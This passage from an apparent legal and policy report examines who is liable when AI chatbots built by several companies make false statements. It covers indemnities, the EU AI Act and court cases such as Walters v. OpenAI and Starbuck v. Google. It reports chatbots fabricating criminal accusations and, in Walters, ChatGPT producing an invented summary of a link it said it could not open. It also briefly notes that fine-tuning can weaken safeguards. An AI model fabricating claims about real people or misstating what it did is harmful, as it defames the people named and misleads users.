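| Anthropic | None named in the indemnity | The claim arises from the customer's own changes, combinations or data |
| Google Cloud | "Responsible AI practices" | Free use, or continued use after the rights holder has complained |
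| Microsoft, for Azure OpenAI | An instruction against copyright infringement, a test report and set filters | The customer can't show that it met the requirements |

Suppose the assistant copies three paragraphs from the news report about the convicted roofer and attaches them to the wrong firm. The newspaper could make a claim over the copying, and the provider might pay. The wrongly accused roofer could also make a claim, because the paragraphs are false about him, but none of these indemnities would cover it. Google Cloud's list of indemnified products includes Grounding with Google Search, which supplies a model with web results. A vendor could therefore have copyright cover for the step where the error occurred, but no cover for the false accusation.

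Microsoft's conditions are the most detailed. The customer's standing instructions must tell the model not to infringe copyright. The customer must test its product for text that reproduces other people's work, fix any significant problem, and keep a report to give Microsoft if someone makes a claim. For products that write open-ended text, the customer must also set one filter to block protected text and another to block attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Customers may use a faster mode that delivers text before the protected-text filter has finished checking it, but Microsoft won't cover anything that filter flags. Existing customers have six months to adopt any new requirement.

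A contract could set very similar conditions for a claim checker, since it can specify a program, a setting and a test report for false accusations as easily as for copying. For now, Microsoft asks for named filters and written results only where it has agreed to pay, and otherwise asks for "thorough" testing.

OpenAI's indemnity does not apply if the customer has modified the output. A vendor whose claim checker deletes an unsupported accusation to protect the roofer has modified the output, so it might lose its copyright cover for the rest of the answer. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower. It applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the change, and deleting a sentence about fraud is unlikely to cause a copyright claim.

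### Promises in the other direction

Customers also indemnify their providers. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers must cover claims related to the applications they build, which would include the directory's assistant. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to the inputs they or their users submit, or to certain kinds of prohibited use. The vendor sent the model the news report about the other roofer, so a lawsuit over the accusation could well count as a claim related to inputs. The plasterer's case is less clear. The model invented the theft without drawing on any page, but the homeowner's question was still an input.

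Both companies' contracts normally limit what either side can owe the other to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, but the limit doesn't apply to indemnities. Suppose the vendor pays $400 a month for the model and a false accusation leads to a $50,000 claim. If the provider has to pay the roofer and the vendor's indemnity applies, the vendor may owe the provider the full $50,000. If the vendor has to pay the roofer, it can normally recover at most $4,800 from the provider, and only if the provider broke the contract. The roofer didn't sign these contracts, so they don't limit whom he can sue.

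A powerful customer can get different terms. The version of OpenAI's agreement that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026 contains no indemnity from the customer, a concession that a ten-person software firm is unlikely to win. The agreement still makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating accuracy.

The contracts also affect whether anyone learns from a mistake. Anthropic may not train its models on business customers' inputs and outputs, and OpenAI has promised not to use them to improve its services unless the customer agrees. Businesses have good reasons to want these terms, but under them a false answer about the roofer is unlikely to become a training example unless the vendor submits it as feedback, which both companies may use. Anthropic also treats each customer's content as confidential, so if it noticed the mistake in the directory's traffic, it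 probably couldn't show the answer to the insurance website that is about to repeat it.

### What the AI Act asks of each company

The AI Act applies to companies outside Europe too, if they place their models or systems on the European market. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sets out the main duties by role:

| Role in the Act | Company in the directory example | Main duties |
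|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Base-model developer | Document the model's design, testing and limits, and inform companies that build on it |
| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | Developer of a very large model | Also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report incidents |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Vendor, if the assistant were high-risk | Manage risks, meet accuracy requirements, build in logs and human oversight, and complete a formal conformity assessment |
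| Deployer of a high-risk system | Directory, on the same condition | Follow instructions, oversee and monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it poses a risk |

*Regulating AI Agents* describes a voluntary code of practice for models above the systemic-risk threshold of about 10²⁵ calculations in training. The code includes extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, but these, like the providers' own monitoring, would do little to help the roofer.

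Teichmann's list of roles notably omits cloud hosts that only run another company's model. Yet Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which reports on a workshop the non-profit held with GitHub in 2024, suggests that hosts may be able to monitor use in much the same way as the companies that build applications.

Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its purpose falls within one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A tool that screens job applicants falls within one of these areas, but an assistant that helps homeowners choose a roofer doesn't appear to. If the screening tool generated a claim that a plasterer had lost his last job for stealing, the tool's provider would have to meet the requirements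 on accuracy and human oversight, and the employer using it would have to keep the logs for six months. Those logs would still exist if a complaint came after the API provider had deleted its own records.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Even for a high-risk system, these duties don't require anyone to check whether a particular statement about a person is defamatory. The closest requirement is accuracy, which applies to the system as a whole. If 10 of every 1,000 answers from the assistant contained a false accusation, the directory's vendor could truthfully report that 99% contained none. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the Act's performance measures, including accuracy, as poorly suited to AI systems that act on their own, whose failures are often unpredictable and spread over many steps.

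Teichmann's summary of what developers must tell vendors mentions the model's limitations only in general terms, so a developer could describe them in one sentence about possible inaccuracies. Reporting how often the model merges people with similar names would be more useful, because the vendor would then know what to test.

### When a vendor becomes a model provider

A company that modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. Its documentation duties then mainly cover the changes it made, and it can rely on the original developer's documents for the rest.

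In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank modifications to a model from light to heavy. The light ones include writing instructions, adjusting settings such as how random the answers are, and giving the model documents to read. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, is a much deeper change. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, is at the heavy end. The directory's vendor wrote instructions and added a web search, which are light modifications, so it did not become a model provider.

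The boundary for fine-tuning is less certain. As a rough test, European Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a company as a provider if its further training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and reports that the EU's AI Office expects very few companies to become providers this way.

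The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to harm, though. Suppose the directory wants more confident answers, and the vendor fine-tunes the model on a few thousand examples that never hedge. This would take a tiny fraction of the original computing and could greatly increase the number of false accusations. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose combining a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change adds or increases risks. Their test would catch this kind of change more reliably, but a small vendor would find it harder to know in advance whether a change would meet the test.

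Williams and colleagues would regulate companies that modify models only if the change is likely to create an unacceptable risk and duties on those companies would reduce that risk meaningfully more than duties on the original developer alone. They consider it necessary to require developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. They think rules for the modifying companies may also be justified, but those who modify models number in the thousands and range from hobbyists to multinationals.

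### Companies that see only their neighbours

Both the contracts and the Act depend on companies passing information to each other. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argued in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that a company in such a chain often sees only the firms it has contracts with. Widder and Nafus found in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023) that engineers tended to place responsibility for harm elsewhere in the chain.

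In the directory example, a complaint therefore moves up one company at a time. If the directory, the vendor and the host each forwarded half of the complaints they received, the developer would receive one in eight.

Neumann and Singh reach similar conclusions in newer work. They compare a finished AI product to a blended soup, in which it may be impossible to tell which ingredient tastes wrong, or whether the fault lies in the combination. They add that an open model solves only part of the problem, because anyone can examine its weights, but the instructions, filters and search software around it may remain hidden.

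A public map of the supply chain could help a little. Cen and colleagues built one from more than 13,000 documents, and anyone can search it by company name. They argue that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations build a system together, and that a map can show where regulation would work best. But public documents leave out private deals, and the coverage is densest around large model developers, so the roofer probably wouldn't find the small vendor behind the directory's assistant.

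*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that duties to disclose information are not enough when responsibility is divided among many parties. For example, even if the developer disclosed everything about its model, the directory wouldn't learn that the vendor's software had left out the address. Most of this research is conceptual, however, and it doesn't measure how often a harmful answer goes uncorrected because each company left it to another.

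Responsibility for the final text is especially unclear when the public uses a tool meant for developers, when a product maker relies on the model's own safeguards, when a company alters a model after its safety tests, or when several models handle the same text.

### A developer tool that the public uses

Developers publish some models for programmers to experiment with, either as downloads or through a web test page. The page's chat box doesn't prevent a homeowner from typing in a roofer's name.

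In the directory's case, the vendor could add a search, a claim checker and a complaint route. Here there is no vendor, so the person who reads the answer is also, in effect, the application's developer, and is supposed to evaluate whether the output is accurate. Google relies on downstream developers for part of Gemma's safety, which makes sense only when there are downstream developers to do that work.

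Robby Starbuck, the person described in the disputed text, was the one who acted. Google answered his lawsuit by distinguishing Gemma, a model, from the Gemini app, a product. That difference matters to a programmer, because a model is a component and the app is a finished service, but it makes no difference to someone the text falsely accuses.

The company that runs the test page has the best chance to catch such an answer. It could restrict access to people with a developer account, filter answers for accusations against named people, or block questions about private individuals. A notice that the tool is for developers is much weaker, since anyone can click past it. If someone downloads the model and runs it on a laptop, only the model's training can help prevent such an answer.

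### A product maker that relies on the model's safeguards

OpenAI lets people build their own versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and share them. Suppose a retired builder makes one called "Check My Tradesman". He writes five lines of instructions and adds no filter, because ChatGPT already has safeguards.

Under OpenAI's terms, the retired builder is solely responsible for any output based on his instructions and settings. He can't inspect the model, run a claim checker on the final text or see most of what OpenAI's filters do. OpenAI runs every layer, so it can do all three. OpenAI advises users in its terms to use only GPTs that they "know and trust". Users can report a GPT that breaks OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI can remove one at any time without notice. OpenAI could therefore catch the false accusation and is the company best able to act on it, even though its terms hold the builder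 responsible.

The maker of a larger product has more control and less excuse. Suppose a company sells a reading tutor for six-year-olds, built on a model from Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's default filters let milder violent and sexual text through, which may be sensible for adults but not for six-year-olds. Microsoft doesn't know that the readers are children unless the company says so, and the company may assume that the filters already block anything unsuitable.

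OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers to let minors use its services without consent from a parent or guardian. That consent allows a child to use the tutor, but it doesn't require anyone to read the stories before the child does. Partnership on AI gives the model's developer the leading role in safety tests and application makers a supporting one, though it also lists safety measures for the specific use. Only the company that chose six-year-olds as its customers can sensibly test what they will read. If it doesn't, the provider may learn of harmful stories from a parent's complaint or a news report. The provider can then suspend the company's access, which stops the harm quickly but leaves every family without a working tutor.

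### A model altered after its safety tests

A developer's tests of the model it released may no longer apply once another company fine-tunes that model. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which training on harmless, commonly used examples accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, including when customers had access only through an API. They also note that verifiable cases of real harm from altered models are surprisingly scarce. This may be because it is hard to prove that the alteration caused the harm.

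Hacker and Holweg give an example close to the roofer's, in which a fine-tuned model falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. They suppose that the fine-tuning examples happened to include several news reports of similar accusations at the professor's organisation, so the model learned to connect the organisation with the crime. The original developer could not have found this fault because it did not exist before the fine-tuning. The company that did the fine-tuning could have found it by asking the altered model about people at that organisation before release.

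To find out who caused such a fault, Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and putting the same questions to both versions. If only the altered one produces the accusation, the company that altered it is probably responsible. They also want the developer to test the original model under standard conditions and the other company to test the altered one in its intended setting.

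The comparison is useful but takes more work than it seems to, because a model's answers vary. If the original model makes the accusation in 5% of answers and the altered one in 10%, a tester needs about 430 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The result also depends on the material the tester gives the models. Given the same four web pages, an unaltered model might well have made the same mistake about the roofer. The tester would then attribute the mistake to the developer, although the vendor's search had caused it.

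### Text that passes through several models

Neumann and Singh describe an imaginary workplace chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A company database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies all this as a crisis, the company's server attaches an intervention plan, and another model writes a therapeutic reply. The result is a formal report on an employee who had a stressful week. No single component clearly failed, but a manager who read the original message before filing the report could have stopped it.

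The same thing can happen to facts. Suppose the directory's vendor uses a cheap model to condense the four web pages into notes, a better one to write the answer, and a third to shorten it for people listening on a phone. The news report gives the convicted man's address, but the notes leave it out. A claim checker that compares each text with the one before it would find that the notes fully support the answer and the answer fully supports the spoken version, even though the homeowner has heard that the wrong man is a fraudster. If each model has a 90% chance of keeping a detail such as an address, the detail reaches the homeowner only 73% of the time.

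The gap widens when the models belong to different companies. OpenAI now lets businesses set up their own agents inside ChatGPT. Those agents may draw on content that OpenAI doesn't control, and OpenAI's copyright indemnity for business customers doesn't cover infringing output that comes from such third-party offerings. The advice to use only agents one knows and trusts isn't much help to a homeowner who is asking because he doesn't know which roofer to trust.

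The company that delivers the final version has the best chance of catching the error and will probably receive the complaint. It should check that version against the original web pages instead of the previous model's text. Every company earlier in the chain therefore has to pass those pages on, and each contract in the chain has to require it.

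## Which company the courts hold answerable

The roofer signed none of these contracts, so if he sues, a court has to decide which company answers for the false statement. Courts have ruled on very few AI products built by several companies. The most useful ruling so far is a German one about a beauty clinic's chatbot.

### A clinic and its contractor

Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, offers treatments such as Botox injections. Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered to book an appointment. When asked further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments". Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles don't exist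 in Germany.

A consumer association sent Aesthetify a warning letter a week later. The company switched the chatbot off at once and had it changed. The chatbot was instructed to answer neutrally when a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter removed the word from its answers. Aesthetify admitted the mistake but refused to pay the association's costs of €260 or sign a binding promise not to repeat it. The association sued under unfair competition law, which forbids businesses from misleading consumers about their qualifications. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on every point.

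Aesthetify's main defence was that its chatbot's answers weren't its own conduct. It argued that the chatbot calculated them from probabilities without any human decision, and that nobody could tell whether a false answer came from the question, the training data or missing safeguards. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's account, explains why this defence failed. A company can act through software if it is responsible for the software and has enough influence over it. The court relied on a 2021 decision by the Federal Court of Justice about a program that assembled contracts from customers' answers. Those contracts counted as the operator's work, although no employee had written them.

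The court inferred that Aesthetify could control how its chatbot spoke to customers because the company had stopped the false answers with an instruction and a filter. This reasoning is convincing for a clinic that knows its own directors' qualifications, but less so for the directory, which can't predict the next false accusation. The clinic's fix was also crude, because some of its current or former doctors do hold specialist titles, and a filter that removes the word would presumably hide those too.

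Aesthetify then said that another company, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot for it, using only text from the clinic's website, which contained no false claims about the directors. The association didn't accept this account, but the account made no difference to the outcome, because German unfair-competition law lets a claimant obtain an order against a business for breaches by contractors who act for it. The court also rejected the argument that Aesthetify had at most failed to supervise a third party, because a chatbot isn't a third party. Nobody sued Curia Consulting, and the developer of the underlying model wasn't involved in the case.

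Finally, Aesthetify argued that customers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles, which were correct. The court knew of no general habit of checking chatbot answers. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more because machines seem to make fewer mistakes than humans, and it doubted that Aesthetify would have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust the answers.

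The ruling didn't depend on whether Aesthetify could have foreseen the mistake. The court added that the company would have lost on that question too, because patients obviously ask about qualifications, health care businesses must take particular care, and the company could easily have fixed the problem before launch. The court left open whether a company also answers for false statements that a user provokes with a leading question, such as "What was the owner convicted of?" when the owner has no convictions. "Is this firm trustworthy?" would not be a leading question.

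Aesthetify faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the three statements. Repairing the chatbot didn't prevent this, because German courts presume that a breach may recur until the business signs a binding promise not to repeat it. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) says the court did so because the question was new. It also says the court held the two doctors responsible. However, the defendant was their company.

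### An airline that blamed its chatbot

Air Canada had tried a similar defence two years earlier. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied, but the airline refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow applications after travel.

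In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's small-claims tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

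The legal basis was *negligent misrepresentation*, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on this and lost money. The roofer couldn't use this rule because it was the homeowner who relied on the false statement. If the homeowner paid a more expensive roofer as a result, his position would be closer to Moffatt's, though a free directory might owe him a lesser duty than an airline owes a paying passenger.

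Air Canada gave no information about the chatbot's nature, so the tribunal couldn't examine how anyone had built or tested it before finding the airline careless. The case therefore doesn't show what would happen if an airline proved that its vendor had caused the mistake. DLA Piper suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may be part of a trend towards holding companies in effect strictly liable (liable even without fault) for what chatbots on their websites say. That seems a fair reading of Hamm but a bolder one of the Canadian case, because an airline with better evidence of its precautions might have won.

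### Companies that ran the whole product

In the next three cases, the defendant both developed the model and ran the product the public used, so no other company could easily share the blame.

The first case concerns a post by Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers users publicly on the social network X. On 6 August 2025 its account listed German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state money. It included Campact, a campaigning group, as getting a "high share" of its money from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and applied for an order against the company that ran the account. The published text doesn't name the defendant, but Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* identifies it as xAI.

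On 23 September the Hamburg regional court issued an interim injunction based on the association's personality right, which protects its reputation. As in the Munich case, the company had to show that the damaging claim was true, and xAI offered no evidence. The court held that xAI had at least adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on its account (LG Hamburg, 2025). It made no difference that an AI had written the post. Readers might even take such a post more seriously, since Grok described its statements as based on facts.

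The court's reasoning depends on who ran the account, not on who trained the model. The court could have reached the same result if xAI had used another developer's model, and it could apply the same reasoning to a directory that presents an assistant's answers under its own name. But the order is weak evidence of how a fully argued case would end, because it is short, the court issued it in an urgent procedure without an oral hearing, and xAI didn't contest the facts.

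*Walters v. OpenAI* got further, and OpenAI won. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, pasted parts of a legal complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the same document. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links, but after he tried repeatedly it produced a summary anyway, in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl had ties to the foundation and a copy of a press release about the case, and within an hour and a half he knew the accusation was false.

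In May 2025 a Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial, on several independent grounds. As Loeb & Loeb explain, the court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the text as fact, given the warnings and what he already knew. Walters also had no evidence of how a reasonable publisher would have acted or how OpenAI fell short, and he admitted that the statement hadn't harmed him. By contrast, the homeowner knew nothing about the roofer's past, believed the answer and hired someone else, so a directory that relied on *Walters* would have a much harder case.

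*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the claim as so weak that the ruling offers only limited guidance. It also points out a problem with judging care by industry practice. OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in trying to avoid such errors. A company that sets the standard will probably always meet it, while a small vendor that can't afford the same efforts may not. To show that the directory's vendor was careless, the roofer should therefore bring an expert to explain how little it would have cost to have the software compare two addresses.

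Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google is at a much earlier stage. It concerns 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including that he had been convicted of assault and had shot a man in the leg. Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged harm, publication to other people or actual malice. In July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) denied that request in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, the judge had to decide only whether Starbuck could possibly prove his claims.

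That low standard explains some surprising parts of the ruling. Starbuck says Google's AI told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a product he accused of constantly inventing things. The judge accepted the number as possible and used it to infer that somebody other than Starbuck had read the 22 statements. Language models don't normally have access to records of their conversations with other people, so the number may well be invented too. Two people also allegedly approached Starbuck after reading false claims, and their testimony would probably be much better evidence.

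To prove actual malice, Starbuck alleges that the AI also admitted a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked (Calvert, 2026, *Defamation by AI Hallucination*). Adams called the theory sensational but let it proceed until the parties have exchanged evidence. A stronger argument is that Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. It isn't clear what the letters said, but if they listed the same accusations, they may show that Google knew the accusations were false.

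The judge in Starbuck's case distinguished *Walters* partly because the court there had evidence about the warnings and the circumstances in which Riehl read the text, as well as an expert's testimony. In Starbuck's case, it wasn't yet clear who had seen which warning. The Georgia court also gave weight to Riehl's disbelief of the accusation, whereas Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed it.

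### No ruling that divides the blame

No court appears to have divided liability for a false statement between a model's developer and a company that built a product on the model. The cases so far have rarely given a court the chance:

| Case | Company sued | What it controlled | Separate company in the chain | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamm, 2026 | Aesthetify | The website and, through a contractor, instructions and filters | The contractor, not sued | Unfair competition | Ban, with leave to appeal |
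| Air Canada, 2024 | Air Canada | The website, including the chatbot | Unknown | Negligent misrepresentation | Damages of C$650.88 |
| Hamburg, 2025 | xAI | The model and the account | None involved | Personality right | Interim ban |
| *Walters*, 2025 | OpenAI | The model and ChatGPT | None involved | Defamation | OpenAI won without a trial |
| *Starbuck*, 2026 | Google | The models and its own chatbots | None involved | Defamation | Case continues |

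The Munich judgment on AI Overviews and *Keene v. Google* would add two more rows like the last three, because Google ran every layer in both cases. Only the defendant in Hamm blamed an identified outside company. No plaintiff in these cases sued a company merely for selling access to a model that another company had built into a product.

Some disputes also end before a court decides which company is answerable. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely stated that he took part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but he dropped the case. Companies in a supply chain can settle who pays under their contracts without a public ruling.

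A claimant often has little reason to ask the court to divide responsibility among the companies. If the roofer gets an order against the directory, the accusation disappears from the page. Suing the vendor and the developer as well would mean more lawyers, perhaps in other countries, and a dispute about software he can't inspect. The directory is more likely to ask for a division, either by bringing the vendor into the lawsuit or by claiming its money back afterwards.

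California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, could affect such disputes. It covers defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system. According to DLA Piper, they can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and "comparative fault" (each party's share of the blame). In the roofer's case, the directory couldn't blame the assistant itself. It could still argue that the vendor's software left out the address, and the vendor could reply that the directory never supplied it. The law doesn't specify how much each should pay. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no American ruling like the German or Canadian one.

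### Who supplied the information

American companies may have another defence that neither Aesthetify nor Air Canada could use. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If a customer posts a false review of the roofer, the roofer can generally sue the customer but not the directory that displays it. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

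The dispute is about who provides the text a chatbot writes. Reason gives the simple argument against immunity, that the chatbot itself is the speaker and so there is no other provider to blame. *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) also argues against immunity, though Baughman is one of Starbuck's lawyers and has an interest in the answer. In Fortune (2025), a commentator on a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI thought it significant that the company hadn't invoked Section 230. He thought the law would almost certainly not cover AI-generated content, but added that no court had settled the question.

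Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues the opposite. It draws on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as a passive system that passed on users' posts without regard to their content. The comparison has two weaknesses. *Taamneh* was about whether Twitter had helped terrorists, and the Court didn't decide how far Section 230 reaches. Twitter's algorithm also chose among posts that users had written, while a language model writes new sentences, such as the one linking the roofer to a conviction, which appeared on none of the four web pages.

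Two March 2026 rulings on Facebook ads rest on a similar distinction. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026) reports that the court in *Bouck* refused Meta Section 230 immunity because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of the ads. In *Suddeth*, the court granted immunity because the claimants had focused on how Meta's algorithms spread the ads. Meta still won *Bouck* later because federal securities law overrode the claims. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2026) reports that courts have generally been reluctant to apply the immunity in recent generative AI cases, at least when a defendant asks for early dismissal.

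These cases can't settle the question for defamation. Google could have raised Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's lawsuit, but it made three other arguments. The judgment for OpenAI in *Walters* did not rest on Section 230 either.

Section 230 could protect the directory for some sentences on a page and not for others. If the directory's assistant displays a customer's review word for word, Section 230 probably protects the directory. If it condenses ten reviews into "customers report that he keeps deposits", protection is uncertain, because customers made the accusation but the assistant worded it. The directory has the weakest claim to protection if the assistant invents a conviction.

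The answer could also differ between companies, though no court seems to have considered this. The directory might argue that the vendor's assistant is "another" provider and that it merely displayed the assistant's text. That would be more plausible if the directory had bought a finished product than if it had asked for a confident tone, since asking might make it partly responsible for the wording. The cloud host has a better argument because it didn't train the model, write the instructions or choose the web pages. The developer would have to argue that the text came from the vendor's instructions and documents. If every company succeeded in blaming another, the roofer would have nobody to sue.

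### Free speech and the state of mind behind it

A company that can't blame another provider may still argue that free speech protects it. In the United States, the most important protection in these cases is the Supreme Court's rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a public official must prove actual malice. Courts later extended the rule to other public figures, and Google and Starbuck have agreed to treat Starbuck as one for the purposes of Google's request.

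Google wanted more protection, arguing that courts should set a higher bar for defamation complaints from the start. Adams traced the idea to federal cases that urge judges to dismiss weak claims quickly, so that reporters, commentators and bloggers can pursue the truth without fear of expensive lawsuits. The judge found no clear rule like this in Delaware. Google also argued that Starbuck's complaint had to show actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, but he has to meet that standard only when he proves his case.

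Actual malice requires knowledge or recklessness, and when the defendant is an organisation, the people responsible for the publication must have had that state of mind. At a newspaper, those people might be the reporter and the editor. Nobody at Google wrote or approved the 22 statements, so it is unclear whose knowledge counts. Google argued that letters to its legal department weren't enough to show actual malice, but Adams would not rule out that department's responsibility, especially since managing an AI product takes a team.

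The problem gets worse when the team works for several companies. Suppose the assistant falsely accuses a well-known politician of taking a bribe from a builder, and the politician complains to the directory, which does nothing. The directory's employees now know about the mistake, but the vendor's and the developer's don't. The politician might be able to prove actual malice only against the directory, even though the fault was in the vendor's software.

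Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests another approach. Since an algorithm can't intend anything, courts may ask whether a company was reckless in designing, training, maintaining or deploying a model that was likely to produce false statements, or in failing to correct them after a complaint. This would extend the inquiry to each company in the chain, because the developer trains the model, the vendor maintains the product and the directory deploys it. It might also make actual malice easier to prove, since every developer knows that its model sometimes produces false statements, but the *Walters* court refused to treat that general knowledge as negligence, let alone malice.

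The free-speech defence is also in tension with Section 230, because a company that claims an answer as its own protected speech has to accept that it is the speaker, while immunity requires it to attribute the answer to someone else. A defendant can plead both in the alternative, but a judge may find it hard to accept both for the same answer.

In Germany, freedom of expression failed as a defence for Google in the Munich case. The Hamburg court ruled against xAI over a false statement of fact, in a short order that didn't discuss that defence.

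A private person like the roofer can win an American defamation case without proving actual malice, but whether he proves it may affect how much he receives. Courts sometimes presume that a false accusation of crime did damage, but the *Walters* court required actual malice for presumed damages because the accusation concerned a matter of public interest. If a court took the same view of a local tradesman's honesty, the roofer would need evidence of a real loss unless he could prove actual malice. He could ask the homeowner to testify about giving the job to someone else.

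### Product liability in the EU

The revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will apply to products newly placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It comes closer than any of these cases to covering the whole chain. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of carelessness. A component's maker can be liable alongside the finished product's maker if the component was defective and made the product defective, and the product's maker had authorised its use. A model inside the vendor's assistant could be such a component. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to settle their shares. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

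However, the directive doesn't cover harm to reputation. It covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Under its preamble, purely financial losses and invasions of privacy are not enough by themselves for a claim. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes the roofer's limited company, and the roofer himself couldn't claim for a lost job.

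Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so a roofer who became clinically depressed after a false accusation might try to use the directive. He would face another obstacle, because the preamble says that information is not a product. A court might treat the false sentence as information, or as evidence that the software that produced it was defective. A homeowner who fell through a roof after the assistant wrongly told him it would bear his weight would face the same uncertainty, but the directive does cover injuries such as his broken leg.

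## How the placement of liability changes each company's effort

Rules about who pays for a false accusation also affect what companies do to prevent one. The directory's vendor has more reason to compare the two addresses first if it expects to pay for the harm to the roofer than if it expects the developer to pay. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory*, many economists judge such rules by whether they minimise the combined cost of injuries and of preventing them.

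### The cheapest preventer

One well-known approach puts liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whom lawyers call the "cheapest cost avoider". Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this idea into a test for courts. The judge decides which party was best placed to work out whether a precaution was worth its cost and to act on the answer, and doesn't have to do that calculation. This is attractive for AI products because few judges know what it costs to retrain a model. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper about AI agents that act for account holders, similarly proposes placing responsibility on the party best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk.

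By this principle, liability should probably fall on the vendor in the roofer's case and on the developer in the plasterer's. But the vendor could also have caught the invented theft by looking for a source. When two companies can each prevent part of the harm, holding only the one with the lower cost of prevention liable leaves the other with no reason to help.

### Two companies that can each prevent part of the harm

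Suppose the assistant's false accusations would cause $100,000 of harm a year if nobody did anything. The developer can train the model to abstain more often, which costs $4,000 and halves the harm. The vendor can add a claim checker, which costs $15,000 and removes 80% of whatever harm remains. In thousands of dollars:

| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
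| Neither | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Developer only | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| Vendor only | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Both | 19 | 10 | 29 |

If only the vendor is liable, it buys the checker and the total is 35. If only the developer is liable, it trains the model and the total is 54. The total reaches its lowest value, 29, only if the vendor buys the checker and the developer trains the model.

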